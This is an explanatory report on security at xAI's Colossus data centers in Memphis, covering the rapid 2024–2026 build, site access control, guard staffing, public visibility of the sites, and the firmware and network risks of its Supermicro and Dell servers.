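# Security at xAI's Colossus supercomputer in Memphis: practices and public record

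## What Colossus is and what has to be protected there

Colossus is a group of data centers in Memphis, Tennessee, that the American artificial intelligence company xAI built to train Grok, its family of language models. Most young AI developers rent computing power from cloud providers such as Microsoft, Amazon or Google, which run the data centers. xAI also rents some computing power, but since 2024 it has trained models in its own buildings as well. At a lab-run site like this, the AI developer itself is responsible for the guards, the machines and the networks.

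Elon Musk founded xAI in March 2023. In June 2024 the Greater Memphis Chamber, the city's business association, announced that the company would build in South Memphis, in a 785,000-square-foot factory that the appliance maker Electrolux had closed in 2020. Many residents and City Council members learned of the plan only that day or the day before. Using an existing building saved time, and by xAI's count the first 100,000 chips were running after 122 days. They were Nvidia H100s, processors that AI developers use to train large models. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI hardware, lists 100,000 chips on September 2, 2024, and 200,000 on February 17, 2025, in its construction record *Colossus 1*. Another 30,000 chips of a newer type followed in July 2025.

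The factory is now Colossus 1. In March 2025 an xAI affiliate paid almost $80 million for a million-square-foot property in the Whitehaven area of Memphis that became Colossus 2. Part of its electricity comes from gas turbines across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. According to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, xAI may have put them there to get faster approval. The first 110,000 or so chips at Colossus 2 were probably running by October 2025.

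While construction continued, xAI bought the company behind the social network X in March 2025, and SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, acquired xAI effective February 2, 2026. SpaceX gave that date in its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), part of the filing an American company makes with the securities regulator before first selling shares to the public. The AI business took the name SpaceXAI in July 2026 and SpaceX Super Intelligence in October, but this report calls it xAI throughout. Anthropic, a competing developer, has rented all of Colossus 1 since May 2026.

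### How large the two sites are

Epoch measures a data center in two ways. IT power is the electrical capacity that the computing hardware needs, without the cooling. Computing power it counts in H100-equivalents, the number of H100 chips that would do the same work; one H100 manages roughly two thousand trillion low-precision operations a second. Epoch's estimates for Memphis run as follows:

| Date | Site | H100-equivalents | IT power |
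|---|---|---|---|
| September 2, 2024 | Colossus 1 | 100,000 | 139 MW |
| February 17, 2025 | Colossus 1 | 200,000 | 278 MW |
| July 22, 2025 | Colossus 1 | 276,000 | 340 MW |
| October 19, 2025 | Colossus 2 | 278,000 | 239 MW |
| April 6, 2026 | Colossus 2 | 556,000 | 490 MW |
| June 15, 2026 | Colossus 2 | 1,112,000 | 946 MW |
| Latest, undated (probably November 2026) | Colossus 2 | 1,475,000 | 1,246 MW |

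According to the last row, Colossus 2 is the largest AI data center that Epoch AI knows of, by power and by computing capacity. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, dated November 6, listed Colossus 2 at 946 MW, behind an Amazon site in Indiana. The higher figure in the last row comes from an undated overview page that appears to be newer. Epoch last updated its database on November 23, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

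All of these numbers are estimates. Epoch reports that its figures for IT power are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 percent of the time, which for Colossus 2 means a range of about 890 to 1,740 MW. The figures are also for capacity, which a site may not fully use.

SpaceX reported 1.7 gigawatts of computing capacity at the end of September 2026, according to Gulf News' *SpaceX revenue soars 161% in Q3*. Epoch's latest estimates for the two Memphis sites total nearly 1.6 gigawatts. The similarity is only limited support for Epoch's estimates, because SpaceX's figure covers the whole company and Epoch took some of its chip counts for Colossus 2 from SpaceX's share filing.

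### What there is to steal or to stop

Model weights are the numbers that training adjusts until a model recognizes patterns, as SpaceX describes them to investors. The company expects its coming models to have several trillion of these values, generally called parameters. At two bytes each, a trillion parameters take up two terabytes, which fits on one ordinary disk. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without its developer and train it further to remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot get the copy back.

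xAI published the weights of Grok-1, its first model, in March 2024, so those no longer need to be kept secret. The weights most worth stealing in Memphis are probably those of models still in training. SpaceX wrote in June 2026 that Colossus 2 was training Grok 5. Software for long training runs normally saves the weights at intervals so that a crash does not wipe out weeks of work, which leaves copies on storage disks as well as in the chips' memory.

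Training data and source code come next. The code contains xAI's methods for building models, which a competitor might value as much as any single model. The data includes posts from X, where users write about 350 million a day. Customer data also needs protection, because its loss would hurt people outside the company. SpaceX counted about 117 million monthly users of Grok's features in March 2026, and people type private things into chatbots. Some of those records may be stored far from Memphis. SpaceX lists cloud computing among the main costs behind its AI losses in 2025, so xAI was still paying for other companies' data centers while it ran its own.

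The chips themselves are worth a lot of money. Epoch puts the capital cost of Colossus 1 at $12.9 billion and that of Colossus 2, as of August 2026, at $35.8 billion.

Continuous operation also needs protection, because an idle site loses money by the hour and a large training run depends on thousands of chips working in sync. Guarding the computer hall is not enough, since much of the equipment that keeps the chips running is outside it: substations, batteries, coolers and, for Colossus 2, turbines in another state.

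Accounts of xAI's security also refer often to API keys and insiders. An API key is a secret string of characters that works like a password, letting a program send requests to a model over the internet under the key holder's identity. Someone who finds a key can query the model, which may be unreleased, and run up the owner's bill. The key does not ordinarily give access to the model's weights, and the company can cancel it within minutes of learning about the leak. An insider is an employee or contractor who misuses access that the company legitimately gave them. Locks and passwords do little against insiders because they already have a badge or login. The remaining defenses are to give each person as little access as the job allows, record what they do with it, and require a second person for the most sensitive steps.

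### Who might try

SpaceX warns investors that states and the groups they sponsor, criminal networks, corporate spies and insiders could attack its computer systems, and that any of them may use AI to improve their attacks. It says it could lose source code and model weights, among other things, and would cover the losses from its own funds. The warning applies to the whole company, including its rocket and satellite businesses. SpaceX also says that past incidents have disrupted its work, but it does not say that any of them happened in Memphis.

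The passage covers only computer systems, so it leaves out people who might threaten the site in person. Thieves could want chips, copper cable or construction tools. Activists might also target the site, because the turbines have made the project unpopular with many of its neighbors. Opponents have mostly used public hearings, permit appeals and a lawsuit that the NAACP and other civil rights groups brought in April 2026, which are lawful and pose no security threat. A protester who climbed a fence or blocked a gate would pose a modest one.

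These groups want different things, so a defense that works against one may be useless against another. A thief needs a truck and a way out. A state's intelligence service would rather copy the weights without leaving a trace, and it can wait years, bribe a technician or tamper with a server before delivery. In a conflict, it might prefer to shut the site down. Competitors have an easier option than burglary. SpaceX warns that they may imitate its models by extraction or distillation, which means putting large numbers of questions to a model and training another on the answers. Security in Memphis would not stop this attack, because it goes through the same public service that paying customers use.

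### What the operator of a site takes on

A customer who rents from a cloud provider hands over a good deal of work along with the money. When a lab runs its own site, these duties come back to it:

- Guarding the land, the doors and the equipment outdoors, day and night, and keeping a record of who went in.
- Vetting the people who work on site. Most of them are not AI researchers. They are electricians, plumbers, cleaners, guards and technicians sent by suppliers, and some can touch a server.
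- Receiving machines and checking that they arrive as ordered, with nothing added or altered on the way. After that somebody has to patch them for years. This includes their firmware, the low-level software inside each component, which runs before or beneath the operating system.
- Separating networks, so that a break-in on the office Wi-Fi or in the computers that run the cooling does not lead to the machines that hold the weights. Where outside companies use the same site, their networks need separating as well.
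- Destroying old disks. Deleting a file usually leaves the data in place until something overwrites it, and in a site of this size disks fail all the time. A broken disk that goes back to the manufacturer under warranty can take weights or customer records with it.

xAI can hire contractors for any of this, but it still has to choose them and check their work. There are real arguments on both sides of the arrangement. A lab that runs its own halls lets fewer strangers near its weights, and it does not depend on a cloud provider's staff or share that provider's machines with unknown customers. On the other side, a large provider has done this work for well over a decade, spreads the cost of specialists over thousands of customers, and faces outside auditors because those customers insist on it. A lab that builds in a hurry has to assemble the same skills while the chips are already running.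 The balance depends on how well a particular company does the work.

A lab manages its own staff accounts, API keys, source code and customer records, even when it rents computers from a cloud provider. A failure in xAI's software accounts is therefore not by itself a failure of the Memphis site. If an employee publishes a key by mistake, the person who finds it can reach a model over the internet, wherever the model runs. The mistake is evidence of how the company handles secrets, but treating it as evidence about Colossus would require showing that the key gave access to a machine there, or that the same people and habits govern access to the site.

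### How far the evidence can be trusted

xAI was a private company, and so was SpaceX when it bought xAI in February 2026. Neither had a general duty to publish accounts of its risks until SpaceX prepared to sell shares to the public later that year, and few operators of data centers describe their defenses in detail. Silence about a control is therefore weak evidence that the control is missing. What the public does have comes from six kinds of source, which deserve different amounts of trust.

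Company statements are the easiest evidence to find, but they are especially prone to overstatement. Satellite images make claims about size easy to check, but not claims about security. In January 2026 Musk presented Colossus 2 as a one-gigawatt data center. *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity* (3DTested, 2026) reports that Epoch AI found about 350 MW of cooling in satellite images, too little to run the 550,000 chips in question even in winter. 3DTested is a minor outlet, but Epoch AI's own record gives an even lower figure for that month, 239 MW of IT power. In the June share filing, SpaceX claimed about one gigawatt for Colossus 1 and Colossus 2 together as of the end of March.

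Securities filings carry more weight, because a company that misleads investors on a material point risks lawsuits and penalties. The same risk leads lawyers to list even unlikely dangers, so a warning about stolen model weights is not evidence that anyone has stolen them. Court papers vary in reliability. A complaint contains one side's allegations, sworn testimony and exhibits are stronger evidence, and a judge's findings are stronger still. Job advertisements are of limited use. An advertisement for a guard or a firmware engineer shows that xAI wanted one on that date, and the listed duties hint at how it organizes the work. It does not show whether xAI filled the post or already had someone doing the job.

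Reports by security researchers are often the most concrete evidence available, since a good one includes enough detail for others to check. But researchers outside a company mostly test what they can reach over the internet, which means websites, code repositories and leaked keys, and seldom the inside of a data center. A public record based on their work will therefore contain more about xAI's software than about its buildings, which doesn't necessarily mean the buildings are safer.

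Outside images are the only kind of evidence about the physical sites that xAI does not control. Epoch AI started its database because the true capacity and progress of such sites had been opaque, as it wrote in *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. Its analysts count cooling units and estimate how much hardware they could serve, or, when they know the number and type of chips, multiply that number by the server power per chip. They trust the second method more, since estimates from the first can fluctuate. In September 2025 they saw that xAI had removed some chillers at Colossus 1 and had apparently not yet connected a third substation, and Epoch AI's estimate for the site fell from 340 to 268 MW before returning to 340 MW in November. Satellite images can show a substation, a row of turbines or a half-finished roof, but not who holds a badge, whether the firmware is up to date or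 how the networks are divided. Anyone can buy these images, so attackers can also learn the outdoor layout of both sites.

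## Construction in 122 days and control of physical access

Construction continued in Memphis after the first chips at Colossus 1 began running in September 2024, initially to double the machine and later to build Colossus 2 and the buildings near it. The guards therefore had to keep admitting workers who needed to be on the site, most of whom had no reason to go near a server.

### From empty factory to first training run

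Musk chose Memphis because of the building. According to NewsNation's *Elon Musk finally reveals ‘why Memphis’ for xAI supercomputer*, he had received quotes of 18 to 24 months for a data center and thought xAI was certain to lose if it waited that long. He concluded that xAI had to do the work itself in an existing building, and a search for vacant factories in good condition led to the Electrolux plant. xAI's *Our gigafactory of compute* gives only the 24-month estimate.

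Published start dates for the project differ slightly. xAI's *Why we chose Memphis* dates the company's arrival in the city to March 2024. The fan site TeslaMagz, a weak source, dates the decision to build to April, and xAI's own timeline puts the groundbreaking in May. Hetzner (2024), in *Elon Musk’s just fired up Colossus*, wrote that xAI selected the site only in June. But the Greater Memphis Chamber announced the project in June, and if xAI's dates are right, work began about a month before the public heard of it.

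The factory gave xAI a head start. Michigan Public's *How Memphis became a battleground over Elon Musk's xAI supercomputer*, a September 2024 report by the public broadcaster NPR, describes a fully air-conditioned building with a cooling tower and heavy power feeds, on 217 acres that xAI was leasing from Phoenix Investors. But an appliance factory needs far less electricity than a supercomputer. The building had 15 megawatts at first, according to R&D World, while Epoch AI estimates 139 megawatts for the first 100,000 chips. It also lacked generators, transformers and separate halls for the computers, according to a VentureBeat article sponsored by the server maker Supermicro.

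xAI made up the difference with equipment that it could truck in. R&D World reports that the company leased generators and a quarter of all the mobile cooling capacity in the United States, and that it used Tesla batteries to absorb the sudden swings in demand that training causes. A permanent supply took longer. In January 2025, as Fortune (2025) reported, the first facility was not yet fully online and a substation was still to come.

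The computers arrived late in the build and were installed quickly. Supermicro assembles its racks, the cabinets that hold the servers, in San Jose, California, so that customers can "plug and play", according to its chief executive (Fortune, 2025). Nvidia says training began 19 days after the first rack rolled onto the floor. Each rack holds 64 chips, according to Data Center Frontier's *The Colossus Supercomputer*, so the first 100,000 chips filled nearly 1,600 racks. Installing them all in those 19 days would have meant more than 80 a day, but training can begin on part of a machine, and Nvidia's written account does not give the number of racks running on day 19. Data Center Frontier also reports a broader claim by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, which is harder to believe, that the entire machine took 19 days to set up, against four years for a normal build.

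### What the 122 days count

On September 2, 2024, Musk wrote that the team had brought the cluster online that weekend and that the work had taken 122 days "from start to finish". Counting back 122 days gives May 3, which fits the groundbreaking in xAI's timeline. The timeline also puts the full 200,000 chips in February 2025, 276 days after groundbreaking, and counting from May 3 gives February 3. The 122 days therefore most likely run from the start of work on the factory to when the first 100,000 chips ran as one system. They leave out the search for a building and whatever xAI negotiated in Memphis in March and April.

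Accounts differ somewhat on when construction ended. The NAACP, which opposes the project, dates the start of operations to June 2024, three months before Musk's announcement, but it may mean activity on the site in general, since generators began to appear there that month. Fortune's January 2025 report instead suggests that the site was still incomplete. The word "online" in Musk's post does not necessarily mean that every chip had reliable power.

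xAI's figure for the second stage is harder to place. The company says that it doubled the machine in 92 days. Added to the first 122, that makes 214, two months short of the 276 in its own timeline. All three numbers can be right only if the 92 days began some time after the first stage ended, probably in early November. Company figures of this kind depend heavily on when somebody starts the clock.

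The 122 days were between a sixth and a little over a fifth of the 18 to 24 months quoted to Musk. This comparison somewhat overstates xAI's speed. According to R&D World, the quotes were for new construction, whereas xAI started with walls, a roof and air conditioning, and ran on temporary power. xAI still built quickly, and it came close to doing so again at Colossus 2. SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip industry, counted 119 cooling units there on August 22, 2025, enough for roughly 200 megawatts, less than six months after xAI acquired the warehouse. SemiAnalysis compares those six months with the 15 that Oracle, Crusoe and OpenAI took on a project of their own.

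xAI attributes the pace to having "questioned everything, removed whatever was unnecessary". It does not list what it removed, so the phrase is no evidence that it cut back on security. Musk's general view is on record, though. Shortly before the launch he told the podcaster Lex Fridman, whom Hetzner quotes, that however fast people think something can go, it can go faster.

### Contractors and crews

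xAI used outside firms for the work Musk described as done "ourselves". The clearest account of how it does so concerns a later project across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, where xAI has been turning another building into a data center. CNR's *1.2-Gig Musk Data Center Rises in Southhaven, Mississippi*, from the construction trade press, reports that xAI affiliates such as MZX Tech LLC, together with the company's own engineers and buyers, manage much of that project directly and divide the work among specialized firms instead of handing it to a single general contractor. CNR names one of these firms, Darana Hybrid, which has installed mechanical and electrical systems, and mentions local subcontractors for particular phases.

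Comparable detail about the factory in 2024 is lacking, but a 2026 job advertisement suggests that Memphis works in a similar way. *Construction Superintendent, Electrical*, published under the company's newest name, SpaceXSI, is for an employee to oversee the outside contractors and crews who build high-voltage systems and underground cable ducts for the Memphis data center.

This arrangement affects security because an owner who hires the trades separately has to compile the list of everyone on the site from many firms, each with its own subcontractors and turnover. On a conventional project, the general contractor usually keeps that list and answers to the owner for everyone on it. However, hiring the trades separately lets the owner deal with each firm directly and remove one without going through a general contractor.

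No reliable figure exists for the number of people who worked on the factory during the 122 days. The city's utility expected xAI to create 300 jobs, but NPR could not establish whether these were temporary or permanent. Finished data centers need few people, and Microsoft told NPR that it employs about 50 at each of its own. Briefly's *Elon Musk's xAI celebrates nearly 3,000 headcount at Memphis site* quotes a 2026 post in which the company said it employs almost 3,000 people locally, "from electricians to engineers, cooks to construction". That figure covers several sites and comes two years after the first build, so it cannot be used to work out how many people were there in 2024. It does show that xAI had not shrunk to the small permanent crew of an ordinary data center.

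Construction continued while machines were running. About a week after Musk's announcement, NPR reported that workers were digging up the land around the factory and construction trucks were coming and going. Inside, xAI was preparing to double its number of chips. By 2025, the Greater Memphis Chamber's *xAI Marks Its Spot in Memphis* listed four xAI sites in the city, one fully operational and another under construction for the company's core work.

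The same overlap then appeared at Colossus 2. Its first chips were probably running by October 2025. In March 2026, xAI applied for another building permit, worth $659 million (The Daily Memphian, *XAI files $659 million building permit*, 2026). The permit is for a 312,000-square-foot building at 5414 Tulane Road (Oladimeji, *Elon Musk’s xAI to Spend $659M on New Memphis Data Center Facility*, 2026). The warehouse that became Colossus 2 is at 5420 Tulane Road.

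### How access control works on a half-built site

Builders want open gates, wide doors and materials close to the work, while data center operators want as few people as possible near the machines. When construction continues beside a running data center, the operator has to control continuously who can enter each area. Little is publicly known about how xAI does this in Memphis, apart from some lines in its job advertisements, so most of the reasoning below is about such sites in general, not Colossus specifically.

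Before workers reach the gate, someone confirms their identity and usually checks for a criminal record. xAI's job advertisements document this step for its own employees. xAI's *Security Operations Center Manager* requires a background check before hiring and another every year, as well as drug tests, and xAI set the same conditions for a construction post in Memphis. Neither advertisement covers people who work for contractors. On most projects their own employers check them, and a subcontractor that needs many more electricians at short notice has a reason to do it quickly. Even a careful background check will not identify a person with a clean record whom a competitor or a foreign intelligence service has recently approached.

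The approved worker then gets a badge, which should open only the doors that the job requires and stop working when the job ends. This is harder in a fast build because crews change from week to week, as when the concrete workers leave and the pipefitters arrive, and each change means issuing new badges and cancelling old ones. Cancelling is easier to neglect because people complain at once if a new badge is late, but nobody complains if an old one still works.

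Badges are only useful if the site has zones. A typical division runs from the outer yard through the building and its corridors to the computer halls, with the storage and network rooms as the most restricted part. These boundaries stay the same for years in a finished data center, but in one that is growing, a room may be a building site one week and a computer hall the next, and plumbers who had access on Friday must lose it by Monday. The people who run the construction schedule need to tell those who program the locks about every such change. Temporary walls and fences help, but somebody has to move them as the work advances.

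Some workers will always need to enter a zone for which they have no clearance, such as a plumber fixing a leak above a running server or a supplier's technician checking a pump. Usually an employee escorts them for the whole visit. One escort can watch two or three people in the same place, but a crew of ten spread along a hall needs several, and the escorts should understand the work well enough to tell a repair from tampering. If there are too few escorts, either the job waits or somebody gives the crew badges that let them work unescorted, and a company that counts its progress in days will feel strong pressure to issue the badges.

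Goods need checking as well as people. Builders bring in crates, toolboxes and cable drums all day, and any of these could hide something being smuggled in or stolen. Theft is the more profitable of the two, because the chips are small and expensive for their size, and a disk that holds model weights fits in a coat pocket. Searching everything would halt construction, so operators tend to let materials move fairly freely in the outer zones and search thoroughly at the entrance to the computer halls.

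The last step is the inspection before the builders hand a hall over to the people who will run computers in it. Staff confirm that locks, cameras and alarms work, look for equipment that nobody can account for, and cancel the builders' access. Servers with anything valuable on them should go in only after that. This step probably suffers most from a tight schedule because it comes at the end, when every idle day is expensive and the racks may already be waiting on trucks. Nineteen days from first rack to first training run would leave little time for it unless staff inspected each hall as it was finished, while others were still under construction. Whether xAI did this is unknown. Part of the inspection also has to be repeated whenever builders return to fix something, as they always do in a new building.

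Building this fast leaves no spare time to correct mistakes in these steps, though all of them remain possible, and xAI had more money to spend on guards than most builders. On a normal schedule, a missed badge or a late inspection can wait until the next day without much harm because the hall is still empty. At Colossus, the servers were running within weeks of reaching the floor.

Data center operators can hire people to test their security by trying to break in. The Information has described a consultant who broke into a data center in the American South for such a test and left without getting caught. Guards stopped his colleague, who had joined a group of employees outside and tried to follow them in. The article's opening does not name the data center, and it is unknown whether xAI has commissioned a similar test in Memphis. The case is mainly a warning against judging a site's security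 by its fences and cameras, since this data center had plenty of both.

### The guard force and the security operations center

xAI's job advertisements are the best dated evidence of how it organized security on the ground. The earliest is xAI's *Security Operations Lead* (2024), which the company posted on June 24. If the build began on May 3, that was day 52. The post was for a person to help manage physical security at the Memphis data center, under a security manager, at $110,000 to $140,000 a year.

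Its list of duties covers much of the security work that any half-built site needs. The lead would oversee guards employed by an outside firm, write security policies and procedures, brief employees, vendors and contractors who worked at the data center, and track the security of deliveries. One duty is to set procedural measures for all these groups "especially during construction cycles". So by the middle of its first build, xAI had recognized the problem of guarding a building site, at least on paper.

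The site may have had guards and rules before June 24. The advertisement mentions an existing security program and a manager above the new post, and that manager may already have been doing all of this work. The advertisement doesn't show when somebody started in the job. If hiring took the usual month or two, the new lead would have arrived between late July and late August, in the last weeks of the build. This timing is a guess, and an internal transfer could have filled the post immediately.

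The second advertisement, online by November 2024, sought a manager for xAI's security operations center, a room where staff watch camera feeds and door alarms around the clock and decide whom to send. (The term can also refer to a team that watches computer networks for intruders, but the duties here are physical.) The manager would help build and staff the center "from the ground up", write its procedures, train its operators and search recorded video after an incident. According to the advertisement, the Memphis center supports all of xAI's facilities.

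The timing is more informative here than with the first post, because training had begun by early September and xAI was still looking for someone to build up its central monitoring room about two months after the machine went into service. Cameras and alarms can work without such a center if guards watch screens at the site, and an advertisement may stay online long after the company has hired someone. The advertisement therefore shows at most that the center was new or unfinished when xAI wrote the text.

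xAI's *Security Specialist* is undated and closed, but the specialist reports to the security operations lead, so xAI probably wrote it around the same time as the first advertisement or later. It offers $30 to $40 an hour for shift work. Specialists respond to incidents together with the guards, support the lead in supervising them, check whether staff follow procedures and take part in emergency drills. They also make periodic inspections of "data hall equipment and personnel". This is the only one of the three advertisements that puts security staff inside the computer halls as a regular duty.

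Together, the advertisements describe a layered arrangement in which an outside firm supplies the guards, xAI employees supervise them and look into the halls, and staff in a central room watch the cameras for all the company's sites. Many large companies have similar arrangements. Contract guards are easier to add quickly, which suits a growing site, but they tend to change jobs often and may know little about what they are protecting. The company's own specialists can make up for that if there are enough of them on each shift. The advertisements do not give the number of specialists or guards.

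### Secrecy and what outsiders could see

The project began in secrecy. When the chamber presented it on June 5, 2024, the chamber's chief executive, Ted Townsend, declined to tell a reporter where the supercomputer would be "due to global security concerns". Officials of the local utility had signed nondisclosure agreements. The utility later refused NPR's request to see its contracts with xAI, saying the applicant was not a citizen of Tennessee.

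The location did not stay secret for long. By September 2024 the national press was describing the former Electrolux factory in detail. The chamber later published the name of the industrial park, and xAI put an aerial photograph of the site on its website. The company could hardly have hidden a building that large, with the power demand of a small city. A state with satellites would not have needed the address. The secrecy of June 2024 therefore affected residents and council members, who had no such means, more than the adversaries that the phrase "global security concerns" suggests.

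The Information reports that employees of a competing data center company flew over Colossus in a propeller plane to learn how xAI had built it so fast. They made several passes, taking photographs and videos. They could see the power and cooling equipment from the air, and they noted the gas turbines and looked for signs of how xAI was removing heat from the building. The report relies on one person with direct knowledge of the flight and on photographs that the reporter saw.

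Environmental groups and journalists have since used the same method for other ends. In April 2025 the Southern Environmental Law Center, a legal advocacy group, published aerial photographs of Colossus 1 to count its turbines and then thermal images to find out which were running, according to its *Inside Memphis’ fight against xAI*. Floodlight did something similar with a drone at the power plant in Southaven for *'A different set of rules'*. Thermal images matter for security because, unlike ordinary photographs, they show which generators are hot, and a viewer can use this to estimate how hard the site is working that day.

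The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* uses Colossus as one of two case studies in how far analysts can use satellites to independently verify the development and operation of data centers. Epoch AI also uses drone images for its estimates of Colossus 2. The site's visibility from above helps people who want outside checks on AI developers.

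Building permits and property records also disclosed much about the project. A permit has to state an address, a size and a value. Wayt used property records and a source who knew the project to report, in *Elon Musk’s xAI Buys Building for Third Supersized Data Center*, that xAI had bought a third building, outside Memphis. Sometimes the work was visible before the project was announced. The Daily Memphian's *Colossus* reports that in late February 2025 contractors were felling rows of pines in front of the Tulane Road warehouse, while the public still did not know what it was for. The chamber announced the second data center in March.

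xAI has also tried to block the view from the ground. Scientific American reported in 2026 that black privacy fabric covered the tall fence around the Southaven power plant along the road, though the metal stacks rose above it. Such a screen makes casual observation harder and keeps staff and vehicles out of sight. It does nothing against a camera overhead.

xAI has controlled what the public sees inside the buildings. The fullest look came in October 2024 from ServeTheHome, a website that reviews server hardware, in an article and video titled *Inside the 100K GPU xAI Colossus Cluster that Supermicro Helped Build*. Supermicro sponsored it, and Musk and his team gave special approval. Data Center Frontier's *xAI’s AI Factories* reports that the visit took months to arrange and covered only the Supermicro part of the machine. According to Tom's Hardware's *First in-depth look at Elon Musk's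 100,000 GPU AI cluster*, the reporter worked under a nondisclosure agreement and xAI blurred and censored parts of the video.

ServeTheHome's filmed tour revealed more about the halls than satellite images could. Viewers learned which servers xAI used, how it grouped the racks and how coolant reached them. The crew could not open a server because the machines were training a model at the time, which showed that xAI had let a camera crew stand in front of running systems. It is normal for a company to allow an approved visit with escorts and a contract, and seeing a rack does not give anyone the model weights inside it. The hardware details are of some use to an attacker choosing which products to study for weaknesses, but much of that information would have come out anyway because Supermicro and Nvidia both advertised their part in the project.

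The tour is poor evidence of how good the security is. xAI chose what to show, the sponsor wanted to sell servers, and the blurring hid whatever the company considered sensitive. A visitor can report that there were locked doors and guards, but not whether they would have stopped an intruder.

### The encounter with a television crew

Hardiman (2026), in *With Musk’s Mississippi turbines, controversy meets innovation* for The Daily Memphian, reports that an apparent member of xAI's security team approached a Memphis television reporter on January 8, 2026, at the opening ceremony for the company's new data center in Southaven. The person showed her a photograph of her and her photographer on a public street near xAI's power plant, about a mile to the south, where they had been filming shortly before the ceremony.

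An xAI employee asked the reporter whether she and her colleague were the two people in the picture. She said yes. The employee told her not to gather the footage and walked away.

Hardiman sees the exchange as an example of tight security and surveillance across the whole complex. It does suggest that somebody was watching the street outside the power plant, and that a picture from there could reach staff at another site in time for them to recognize someone in it. A central operations room is supposed to provide this kind of coordination, although there is no mention of one in the account. A single episode at a press event is weak evidence about security on an ordinary night shift, and both the filming and the conversation took place in Mississippi, not at the computer halls in Memphis. The two people were also easy to find, because they were journalists with a camera who went on to attend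 the company's ceremony.

People in the United States may generally film what they can see from a public street, so the instruction probably had no legal force. It may also have been a poor use of the guards' attention, because anyone planning to damage the plant could already study it in public aerial and thermal images, and a local news crew adds little to those. Still, guards routinely ask strangers with cameras who they are, because someone preparing a crime may look much the same from a distance.

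The encounter involved no break-in, theft or arrest. It is unclear from press accounts of the build whether any of these has happened at the Memphis and Southaven sites, and companies seldom announce cable thefts or trespassers. Police reports and court files in Tennessee and Mississippi would be better evidence than anything xAI or its suppliers have published.

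## Servers from Supermicro and Dell, their firmware and the network

The servers at Colossus 1 came from Dell and Supermicro, which sell similar machines built around Nvidia's chips to many other customers. In June 2024 Musk wrote on X that Dell was assembling half of the racks and Supermicro the rest. The main technical account, ServeTheHome's October 2024 tour, covered only the Supermicro part, so much less is known about the Dell machines.

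Each Supermicro server in the tour holds eight H100 chips. Eight servers share a rack with a pump unit that circulates the coolant, and eight racks form a group of 512 chips. The first 100,000 chips filled four halls of 25,000 each, according to Supermicro's reprint of the tour's text, *Inside the 100K GPU xAI Colossus Cluster* (Kennedy, 2024).

The servers exchange data over Ethernet, the same basic technology that connects office computers, while many supercomputers use a specialized alternative called InfiniBand. xAI chose Nvidia's Spectrum-X Ethernet and BlueField-3 network cards. Each server has nine links of 400 gigabits per second, one for each of its eight H100s and one for its ordinary processors. ServeTheHome reports that the processors' link runs through separate switches, and that a slower network connects the management interfaces and environmental devices.

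This division is common in large computing clusters, mainly because it keeps other traffic from slowing down the chips. It also helps security if strict rules govern what may pass between the networks, but a visitor cannot see those rules by looking at the cables.

Almost every storage server in the tour also came from Supermicro, though the software on them came from several vendors. VAST Data and DDN, two competing storage companies, have both said they took part in the project. Many of the servers use flash drives, which have to be erased differently from spinning disks.

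The site's hardware became less uniform as it grew. In his September 2024 post, which Fortune (2024) reproduced, Musk said that the expansion to 200,000 chips would include 50,000 of Nvidia's newer H200s. Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design* cites an estimate by the investment bank Mirae Asset of about 150,000 H100s, 50,000 H200s and 20,000 GB200s, a still newer type. Epoch AI puts the number of GB200s at 30,000. Tom's Hardware attributes the mixture to xAI's haste in installing whatever chips it could get at the time. Colossus 2 uses only chips from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the GB200. Each additional generation gives maintenance staff another set of firmware versions and update procedures to manage.

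### Management controllers and the scale of the work

Each server contains a second, much smaller computer called the management controller. It has its own processor and software, and it keeps working when the server is switched off. Sites with thousands of servers depend on it because it lets technicians restart a machine, open a remote screen, install an operating system or load new firmware without walking to the rack.

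An attacker who takes over the controller gets the same powers. SC Media's *IPMI bug in BMCs found after 22 years, exposes 24,000-plus servers* quotes a security executive who considers this close to having physical access to the server. Security software usually runs inside the server's operating system, so it does not monitor the controller.

Wiping the server's drives and reinstalling the operating system does not remove an attacker who has altered the controller's software, because that software is stored on a separate memory chip on the motherboard. The altered controller can still interfere with the new system. The Hacker News' *24,650 Internet-Exposed BMCs Disclose IPMI Password Hashes Before Login* (2026) describes this persistence as one of the main reasons attackers want these devices. Removing the intruder requires reloading the controller's software by a method the intruder cannot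 influence, or replacing the board.

Attacks on server controller firmware have happened. Help Net Security's *Exposed BMCs hand out password hashes before login* (2026) mentions iLOBleed, malware that hides in the controller firmware of some HPE servers and that earlier research tied to destructive attacks. HPE is not among the known suppliers of Colossus.

At eight chips per server, the first 100,000 chips fill 12,500 servers, or 3,125 in each hall. The tour confirms this layout only for Supermicro's half, but Dell's half is probably the same because the Nvidia board that server makers buy normally holds eight chips. xAI therefore had 12,500 controllers to isolate and update, along with the chips' 100,000 network cards, which also run firmware. Storage servers, ordinary computing servers and switches add to the total. With the same layout, the 200,000 H100s and H200s in Mirae's estimate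 would need 25,000 servers.

### A server's path from the factory to a training run

There is some evidence about how xAI handles deliveries, the management network and repairs. Its practice for the other steps is unknown, so most of what follows describes what any operator of such a site has to do.

Supermicro sells the server that most resembles the ones in the tour only as part of a complete liquid-cooled rack, according to its *SuperServer SYS-421GE-TNHR2-LCC*. Workers install the chips, cables and cooling before the rack leaves the San Jose factory. An insider there or at a parts supplier could fit an altered component or load altered firmware. Careful buyers ask for a list of all components and their serial numbers, specify the firmware versions and send someone to watch the final tests.

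Supermicro's *Security Center* advertises protections against this kind of tampering, including digitally signed firmware, a hardware "root of trust" that checks firmware before it runs, and three server products that the company makes entirely in the United States. It is unknown which of these xAI ordered or switched on.

The racks then travel some 2,000 miles to Tennessee. A rack with 64 H100s is probably worth more than a million dollars, so theft is the most likely problem on the way. A state's intelligence service might also open a machine in a warehouse, tamper with it and send it on. Operators use tracked vehicles and seals that show whether anyone has opened a door or a crate. xAI's June 2024 advertisement for a security lead listed tracking the security of deliveries as one of the duties, which could mean seals and inspections or little more than a log at the gate.

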